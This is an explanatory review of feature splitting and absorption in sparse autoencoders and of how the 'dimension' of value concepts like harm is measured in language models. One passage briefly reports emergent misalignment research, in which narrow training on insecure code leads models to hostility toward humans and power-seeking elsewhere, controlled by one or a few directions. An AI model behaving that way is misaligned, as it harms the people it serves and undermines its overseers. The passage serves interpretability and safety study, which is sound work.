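# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the dimensionality of value concepts in language models

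## Directions, features and the different meanings of dimension

Feature splitting occurs when researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal states into parts a person can interpret. A small autoencoder might have a single part that responds to every sort of deception. In a larger one, several narrower parts may replace it, such as one for lies in conversation and another for financial fraud. Other methods find that deception, harm or bias lies along one or a few directions inside the model. These methods suggest that a language model represents a value concept (a concept that carries a judgement of good or bad) in very few dimensions, while sparse autoencoders suggest a great many. Part of this difference may come from the models, but part of it arises because researchers use the word "dimension" for at least six different quantities.

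### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the models that *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) covers, the list has between 768 and 4,096 entries. An activation is a point in a space with one axis per entry, and a direction is an arrow from the origin, just as in three-dimensional space.

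Multiplying the matching entries of an activation and a direction of length one, then adding the products, gives how far the activation lies along that direction. For an activation with only three entries, (5, 2, 10), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such directions to thousands of sliders that the model sets afresh for every input.

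Researchers care about directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores each property it uses as a direction of its own. The modern form of the claim comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account, when several properties are present at once, the activation is a weighted sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction for property i, and fᵢ measures how strongly the property is present. Only this sum is linear. The model may need complicated computation to determine whether a sentence is sarcastic, but the result enters the activation as one number times one direction.

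From here on, "concept" means a property that a human can name, such as harmfulness, however the model represents it, and "feature" means a property that the model itself represents. One concept may correspond to one feature, to dozens, or to none.

Much of the early support for the linear representation hypothesis came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", which suggests that the space has a direction for gender. How often this arithmetic works depends on the analogies tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

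The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false because, for example, language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which does not fit on a single line. Almost no result could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only once a researcher has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the property and the dataset. Claims about dimension also depend on these four choices.

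Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, accommodate circular features by giving each feature a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. A feature adds a point in its subspace to the activation when it is present and nothing when it is absent. An ordinary direction is the case where the subspace is a line. The days of the week, which form a circle, need a plane.

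### Finding the direction for a concept

Researchers use examples to estimate a model's directions, because they are unlabelled. For a harm direction, they would collect harmful and harmless texts, run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.

One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score w · x + b from an activation x. Training adjusts w and b so that harmful texts score above zero and harmless ones below, as often as possible. The vector w is the estimated direction. If the probe also correctly classifies texts it was not trained on, the concept is linearly readable at that layer. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe separated true statements from false ones across a range of topics, and other work in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable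 early in a model's training.

The other common method, the difference in means, needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the harmless texts from that of the harmful texts, generalising the subtraction of "woman" from "man". The two methods can give different directions from the same data. If both groups of texts also vary widely in formality, for example, a probe can learn a direction that is insensitive to that variation, whereas the difference in means always points from the harmless average to the harmful one.

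Both tools reflect any quirks in the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction derived from a finite set of contrasting examples may also pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. If the harmful texts are also ruder than the harmless ones, the "harm direction" partly represents rudeness.

How well a linear probe detects a concept can also depend heavily on how the researcher words it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying the piece on a square as black or white, but reached 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A researcher who tried only the first wording could have concluded that the model stored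 the board non-linearly.

A successful probe establishes less than people often assume. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about a feature by strength and put probe results near the bottom, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. To support a stronger claim, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether behaviour changes too. Researchers usually do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and then looking at what it writes. An ordinary two-way probe and a difference in means are also limited because each returns exactly one direction, however the model arranges the concept. A good score therefore shows that one direction is enough to tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't show what else the model represents about harm.

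Lee and colleagues discuss a proof by Park and co-workers that three meanings of a linear concept coincide under a suitable rule for measuring angles and lengths. The first is that all contrasting pairs of examples differ within one shared subspace, the second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change it. The proof covers only the last layer of a model, just before it picks the next token. For sentiment and toxicity, both probing and steering work best in the middle layers, where there is no such guarantee, so researchers have to test whether the two methods agree there.

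### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks do this by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), for any fixed tolerance, the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

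Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for "cooking" and "poison" overlap slightly, so that one unit of cooking produces a reading of 0.1 along the poison direction. A recipe with cooking at strength 5 then gives a poison reading of 0.5, even though it involves no poison. This interference is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most texts. Only a few small errors then add up on any one token, and a later step can remove weak readings.

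Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the others. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at other angles. In a slightly larger version, with twenty features and five numbers, the extra features first appeared in pairs that shared a line and pointed in opposite directions.

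How well two features can be recovered from an opposite pair depends on the decoder. The network stores the single number f₁ − f₂. If the two features almost never occur together, a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can therefore recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer. A purely linear decoder cannot set negative values to zero, and according to Shi and colleagues it can recover at most half of each feature's variance.

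If activations are sums of a few sparse features from a very large set, it makes sense to look for all the features at once, without listing concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by learning to reconstruct each activation from a few active units out of many. Each unit is called a latent and contributes a single direction to the reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. They, like much of the literature, call these units "features". "Latent" is the safer word because the units are part of the autoencoder, which can split one feature of the model across several of them.

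### Why the number matters

Some writers argue that human values are easy for a model to learn, and they cite low-dimensional representations as support. An early version of the argument is Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which calls values "relatively computationally simple" and observes that a reward model, the component that scores a language model's outputs during training, is often just a small network or a single linear layer on top of the main model. The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* states the dimensional argument most plainly. It considers a learner that has to infer what people value by watching them act. A bound from Abbeel and Ng gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which grows a little faster than k, the number of features that the values depend on. The post calculates that reducing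 k from 1,000 to 10 cuts this number by a factor of about 200. With a thousand features and a long planning horizon, the number is around 20 billion, which the post regards as hopeless. It concludes that people's values must be low-dimensional if they can be learned at all. As evidence that they are, it cites an experiment in which four components, with about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on human preferences.

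A commenter under the post cites emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. One direction, or a handful, often controls the effect, and the commenter infers that a very small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality. Another commenter objects that a single direction for goodness is not a short description of goodness. Whether bad behaviours share a representation matters in practice. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* points out that if insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking each had a separate representation, developers would have to find them one at a time and could never be sure they had found them all. The evidence for a shared direction is mixed. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a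 direction from one misaligned version of the model Qwen-14B also reduced bad behaviour in versions trained on different data. But the smallest modification that made the model misbehave worked through a direction almost perpendicular to that one, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

### Six quantities called dimension

When someone reports that a concept is low-dimensional, the number behind the claim could be any of the following.

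- Span dimension is the number of independent directions needed to contain all of a concept's variation.
- Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a set that may be curved. A car's position on a winding road takes one number, the distance from the start, however much the road bends.
- Effective rank is the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, perhaps 90%. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the data's spread each one accounts for.
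- Erasure rank is the number of directions that a researcher must remove from the activations before a given class of probe can no longer detect the concept.
- Intervention dimension is the number of independent directions along which pushing the activations changes the relevant behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.
- Latent count is the number of latents in a particular sparse autoencoder that respond to the concept.

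Karasan (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that several such measures quantify different properties and need not agree. The researcher must also choose the share of variance for effective rank, the class of probe for erasure rank, and the size of the autoencoder for latent count. Different choices can give different numbers for the same model and concept.

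Estimates of intrinsic dimension can depend on the sample, even when the measure has no obvious setting to adjust. Researchers have used intrinsic dimension to compare parts of speech, but *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that the difference between nouns and adpositions (words like "in" and "under") reversed once the samples were matched for how many distinct words they contained. A higher figure for nouns therefore may not reflect richer meanings. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found intrinsic dimensions of about 5 to 38 across entire datasets, so a figure of five for one concept would hardly count as small.

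In the most uncomfortable of these cases, Karasan rotated a model's activations into new coordinates and changed its weights to match, so that every output stayed the same. Karasan then applied parallel analysis, a standard rule for deciding how many principal components to keep, which compares the data with a shuffled copy. In a control that isolated the effect of the shuffling, the recommended number changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the spread of the data along its principal components had not changed. A rule that keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance would have recommended the same number before and after the rotation, because it depends only on that spread.

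### An invented harm concept

A made-up case with a known answer helps show what each measure detects. Suppose a model represents harm with three coordinates. The first, h, is 1 if a text is harmful and 0 if it is not. The other two, u and v, place the kind of harm on a circle around the origin, with similar kinds next to each other. The order might be violence, threats, blackmail and fraud, followed by other kinds that lead back to violence. Harmless text has no kind of harm, so it is at the centre of the circle, where u and v are both zero.

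In the base version, strength is fixed. One harmful text differs from another only in kind, never in degree. With θ for the angle that marks the kind, and a circle of radius one, the coordinates (h, u, v) are:

- harmful text: (1, cos θ, sin θ)
- harmless text: (0, 0, 0)

Once the data includes harmless text, the harmful points span three dimensions, because the circle extends along both u and v and the step from harmless to harmful runs along h. The circle has intrinsic dimension one, since the angle θ is enough to locate any point on it.

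In Michaud and colleagues' terms, harm in this example is a single feature with a three-dimensional subspace, and it contributes nothing when the text is harmless. The circle is modeled on the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged this way in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, but no comparable result supports a circle of harms. The example is also easier to analyze than any real case because the three coordinates are directly visible. In a real model, they would be mixed with everything else the text is about in a vector sum with several thousand entries.

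## What feature splitting is and how it is measured

A sparse autoencoder trained on this invented model would receive only the vectors (h, u, v). Before training, the researcher fixes the dictionary size, which is the total number of latents. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from the number of features in the model, which is unknown. Splits appear when the researcher trains again with a larger dictionary.

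### From an activation to its reconstruction

The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet have the standard two layers. The first, the encoder, computes one number for each latent i from the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent therefore works much like a linear probe with a cut-off. It is active only if x lies far enough along eᵢ. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per active latent, plus a constant vector c:

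x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. Raising λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

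In the harm example, take a violent text with θ = 0, so its activation is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the dictionary has a single latent for harm, with encoder and decoder directions both equal to (1, 0, 0) and all constants zero. The latent's value is 1, the reconstruction is (1, 0, 0), the squared error is 1 and the loss is 1 + λ. For a harmless text, all of these are zero. This latent separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, but it reconstructs violence and fraud identically. A bigger dictionary can include latents that distinguish them.

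Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. This design, called TopK, lets the researcher directly choose L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

### Claude 3 Sonnet at three dictionary sizes

The best-known example of splitting comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who trained their three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents with similar decoder directions. One "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary with 1 million latents became two in the dictionary with 4 million and eleven in the dictionary with 34 million. The eleven represented more specific things connected with the city.

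Some new latents did not come from old ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest dictionary had nothing similar in the same neighbourhood. So a larger dictionary does at least two things: it divides concepts that already had a latent, and it adds latents for concepts that had none. Splits are difficult to measure mainly because these two changes are hard to tell apart.

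Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They ran each borough's name through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude describe what each one responded to, and asked a human rater whether the description was specific to that borough. This method would have missed a latent that ranked sixth, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher.

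Whether a concept gets its own latent seems to depend mostly on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A live latent is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

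The word "live" matters a good deal here. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which leaves roughly 12 million. The threshold is then about 1 in 12 million:

- A concept that appears once per million tokens is twelve times more frequent than the threshold and very probably has a latent.
- A concept that appears once per 12 million tokens has slightly better than even odds.
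- A concept that appears once per billion tokens almost certainly has none. It would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

Only 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, so going from "1 million" to "34 million" multiplied the live latents by about 11, although the total grew 32-fold. The live count is slightly uncertain for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fired once per 12 million tokens would have a good chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample and being classed as dead.

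A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York state. The same could be true of a rare kind of harm, such as blackmail with stolen photographs, if there are latents for blackmail and for photographs. If the frequency rule extends to value concepts, the number of latents for harm depends on how often people write about each kind of harm, and training the autoencoder on different text would give a different number for the same language model. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence for the rule comes from things with unambiguous one-word names, and people often describe deception without using the word.

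### Matching latents by direction

Researchers usually find splits by comparing decoder directions across two dictionaries. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the closest match in the smaller one by cosine similarity. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.7, that match counts as the latent's parent. Several latents with the same parent indicate a split.

The days of the week are a clear example of feature splitting. In the comments on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, one of them wrote that a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. The old latent's direction was close to the average of the new ones. A commenter asked whether the new latents are alternatives, with only one active at a time, or usually fire in mixtures and jointly describe a position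 in a small subspace. Answering this requires checking which latents fire together, because cosine similarity only compares their directions.

A latent's direction can also stay nearly the same while the inputs it fires on change. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one latent detected the prefix "a" and fired on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, a latent with nearly the same direction fired on only 24% and 39% of them, because new latents for "ab" and "as" fired on most of those inputs instead. This is close to what the literature calls absorption. Comparing directions alone would probably miss the change.

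Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except for their random initialization. They paired the latents one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so they weren't just noise. If most latents in a small and a large dictionary on Llama don't match, the difference in size may not be the reason, because retraining at the same size would produce a similar mismatch.

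Paulo and Belrose found more agreement in smaller dictionaries and in those trained with the sparsity penalty above instead of TopK. Dictionaries of different sizes also have more in common than the word "splitting" suggests. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. When they matched latents by the texts that activated them instead of by their directions, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

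*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes dividing each latent's activity among latents in the other dictionary, rather than requiring an all-or-nothing match. A split then shows up as a set of shares. The researcher still has to choose whether to compare latents by their decoder directions, their activations or their effects on the model, and these comparisons can give different answers.

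### Counting splits with sparse probes

Sparse probing measures splitting within a single dictionary by counting how many latents are needed to detect a concept with known labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word as the concept, since its labels are beyond dispute. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They then picked the k latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone.

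Chanin and colleagues scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that start with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with the letter that the probe flags). If going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. In one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, the score for "L" jumped when the probe went from one latent to two. One latent responded to lowercase "l" and the other to uppercase "L". The score for "N" barely changed. They don't regard a split like the one for "L" as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and a researcher might want either the two separate latents or their union.

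Suppose a latent detects 85% of harmful texts with no false alarms. Its F1 is 2 × 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.92. If a second latent brings the total to 95%, F1 rises to 0.97 and the test counts a split. If the second latent instead responds only to blackmail, and blackmail makes up 3% of harmful texts, F1 rises by less than 0.02 and the test does not count a split. A concept could have many such narrow latents and still get a count of one. The test also needs labels, which are much easier to get for first letters than for harm. A positive result shows that several latents together detect the concept in this dictionary, but not that a smaller dictionary had a single broad latent for it.

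The number of splits depends on L0 and the training method as well as on dictionary size. Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in dictionaries with a lower L0, meaning fewer active latents per token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard design with one that trains the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Both dictionaries had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The standard dictionary needed an average of three latents per letter, compared with one for the Matryoshka dictionary.

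Peng and colleagues found that the best single latent for the prefix "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again in the largest dictionaries. The larger dictionaries also had more active latents per input, with 128 in the largest and 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents.

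*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on a toy network with 64 hidden units, whose task limited the number of meaningful features. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising at every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. These results need not conflict with the prefix experiment, because the toy experiment counted features across the whole dictionary, while the prefix experiment measured how well one latent detects one known property. A dictionary could do well on one measure and badly on the other. A count of a model's latents for harm means little without the L0.

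### Stitching two dictionaries together

Stitching is an experiment meant to separate the San Francisco cases from the earthquake cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary was missing. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary was already reconstructing that part of the activation, and the sum now contains it twice.

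Cosine similarity serves as a shortcut, since testing every combination would take too long. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as "novel" if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller one is below 0.7, and as a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. For example, one novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note".

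Bussmann and Leask give the full breakdown for this first doubling, from 768 to 1,536:

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

This work is often summarized as showing that about a third of the latents are novel when the dictionary doubles. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the figure to Leask and colleagues, and the earlier post by Bussmann and Leask puts it at 35%. In the first doubling, which is the one with a published breakdown, 657 of 1,536 latents are novel, or 43%. Bussmann and Leask do not specify which pair of dictionaries their 35% comes from, so it may describe other doublings.

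Even the 43% figure is misleading about what the extra latents are for. Doubling the dictionary added 768 latents. Since 657 latents in the larger dictionary are novel, the other 879 cover what the original 768 covered, which is only 111 more than before. On these numbers, most of the added capacity went to things the small dictionary had missed, and little went to splitting. Retraining noise can't explain much of this, because 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size.

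The classification depends heavily on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 281 reduced the error when added, so by the direct test they supplied something new. In total, 909 of the 1,536 latents (59%) reduced the error. For two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get a sensible division.

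An idealised case shows why the dividing line might fall near 0.7. Suppose an activation of length one lies exactly along a child latent, and the small dictionary has only the parent, at cosine similarity s. The small dictionary can reconstruct only the part along the parent, which leaves a squared error of 1 − s². Adding the child at full strength gives the whole activation plus the parent's contribution, so the error becomes s². The addition helps when s² is less than 1 − s², or when s is below about 0.707. In this idealised case, stitching therefore labels the child "novel" when the parent accounts for less than half of the child's squared length, whether or not the two belong to the same concept.

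The harm example is just above this threshold. The broad latent points along (1, 0, 0), and a latent for one kind of harm points along (1, cos θ, sin θ), so their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.707, and all the narrow latents count as reconstruction latents. If the circle had a radius of 1.2 instead of 1, the similarity would be 0.64 and all of them would count as novel, although each would still represent a kind of harm. Some of the 657 novel latents could therefore be products of a split.

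The reconstruction group is mixed too, containing both true splits and near-copies of old latents, such as one for the word "with" that has a similarity of 0.99 to its counterpart. Leask and colleagues also found latents that resembled several parents at once. They compare these to a "blue square" latent in a large dictionary, where a smaller dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square". When they replaced groups of parents with the matching latents from the larger dictionary, most swaps increased the error, but almost all reduced the number of active latents.

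### Breaking latents into smaller parts

If some latents are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. Their meta-SAE for a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

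To check that such breakdowns make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the narrow latents of a large dictionary are, to a fair extent, sums of the broader latents of a small one.

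A dictionary might split a value concept, with latents for fraud, threats and blackmail but none for harm in general. If the three directions share a component, as they do in the invented example, a meta-SAE could recover a direction for harm that isn't in the list of latents. Counting latents would give three, but the meta-SAE would decompose them into one shared component and some differences.

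The decomposition is only partial, however, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The share explained also depends on the training method. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues got 55% for a standard dictionary and 42% for their nested design. The meta-SAE uses only the decoder directions, not which texts activate a latent or how the language model uses it, so its breakdown of "Einstein" is not evidence that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

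*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) used decomposability as a training signal. It trained a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalized the main one whenever its directions were easy to rebuild from a few meta-latents. On GPT-2 Large, a moderate penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. It also separated two senses of "too" ("too hot" and "me too") that the ordinary autoencoder had put in one latent. The strongest penalty raised the correlation by about 3% and damaged the reconstruction. Levinson attributes this to some latents sharing a direction because the things they stand for are related, so that forcing them apart distorts the dictionary. Levinson also thinks that a separate latent for Einstein may be worth having, even if a meta-SAE can decompose it.

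## Why training for sparsity splits, absorbs and merges features

Training can produce a latent for Einstein even if the language model has no separate feature for him, because replacing several active latents with one combined latent lowers the sparsity penalty. The same pressure can stop a broad latent from activating on some of the cases it should cover. Reconstruction error causes a different problem in small dictionaries, where it favours latents that blend several features.

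### Two features, three latents

In a simple example, a model has exactly two features, A and B, such as deception and money, whose directions a and b are perpendicular and of length one. Each feature is present on 10% of tokens, always at strength 1, and both are present on 8% of tokens. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its L0 is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

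Three latents can do the same job with less activity. One responds to A without B (2% of tokens), one to B without A (another 2%), and one to both at once (8%). No two are ever active together, so L0 is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.12. An ordinary encoder can implement this. The direction a − b gives 1 when A is alone and 0 when both are present, and b − a does the same for B. The direction a + b, with a constant of −1, gives a positive value only when both are present.

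A researcher who read the texts that activate the third latent would probably label it "fraud" and might conclude that the model has a fraud feature, even though the model in this example was defined without one.

The example follows a toy model from *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), which shows that the three-latent L0 equals the sum of the two features' frequencies minus their joint frequency. It is therefore lower than the two-latent L0 whenever the features sometimes occur together. Even if A and B were independent and overlapped on only 1% of tokens, L0 would fall from 0.20 to 0.19. The penalty in the loss given earlier multiplies each latent's strength by its decoder length, and a + b has length √2. On a token with both features, the penalty therefore falls from 2 to about 1.41, while L0 falls from 2 to 1.

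Space in a small dictionary is limited, so the third latent takes the place of one that could reconstruct something else. A larger dictionary relaxes this constraint, so the number of such splits should grow with dictionary size, even if the language model stays the same.

### A broad latent with holes

Deception and money can each occur without the other, but blackmail always involves harm. Suppose harm is a parent feature present on 20% of tokens, and blackmail is a child feature present on 5% of tokens, all within that 20%. If each feature's latent is active wherever the feature is present, L0 is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

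Alternatively, the blackmail latent can write both the harm and blackmail directions when it is active, while the harm latent stays off. The harm latent is then active on 15% of tokens and the blackmail latent on 5%, for an average of 0.20 active latents per token. The reconstruction is still perfect, and this time the reduction requires no extra latent. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption".

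They also proved that the sparsity penalty favours absorption. In their proof, δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On a blackmail token, the harm latent fires at strength 1 − δ, and the blackmail latent's decoder supplies the missing δ of the harm direction. Every value of δ gives perfect reconstruction, but the sparsity penalty in this example is 0.25 − 0.05δ, so training pushes δ towards 1. The proof leaves out the length of the decoder direction. Including it lowers the maximum reduction in the penalty from 0.05 to about 0.03 but does not change the conclusion.

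In a toy experiment with four features, Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present, while the latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct. Even when the hierarchy was looser, with the child occurring alongside its parent 95% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. A variant of TopK, which has no explicit sparsity penalty, gave the same pattern, since using one fewer active latent in one place allows another to be used elsewhere to improve the reconstruction.

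Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who read only the examples where the broad latent fires would have no reason to suspect that it misses "Lily".

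### Absorption on the first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues drew their main evidence from Gemma 2 2B and a public set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on it, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The prompts gave a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They compared the latents with a linear probe on the activation at that word, and no autoencoder had latents that matched the probe.

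One of the smaller dictionaries had a latent for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for the word "short" fired. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

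Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used that contribution by setting single latents to zero and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared, so it had come from the S component rather than from anything else the latent encodes about the word.

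This shows that the information was in the activation and that the model relied on it, even though the latent a researcher would label "starts with S" was inactive. But the model may not have a single feature for S that covers every word. The probe's direction comes from labels the researchers chose, and a model that stored "short" as one direction with an S component built in could give the same result. Calling the inactive S latent a failure assumes that the parent feature exists in the model. That assumption is reasonable for spelling, but whether a model has one general feature for harm is still an open question.

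To calculate an absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues first identified the latents that counted as ordinary splits of a letter. They then looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if another latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and its effect on the answer exceeded every other latent's by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues used the same method and measured a rate of 0.49 for their standard dictionary at an L0 of 40.

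These rates probably understate how often absorption occurs, because the test ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent fires weakly. Adjusting L0 doesn't solve the problem. At low L0, the first-letter latents gave few false alarms but missed many words, while at high L0 they missed few words but gave many false alarms.

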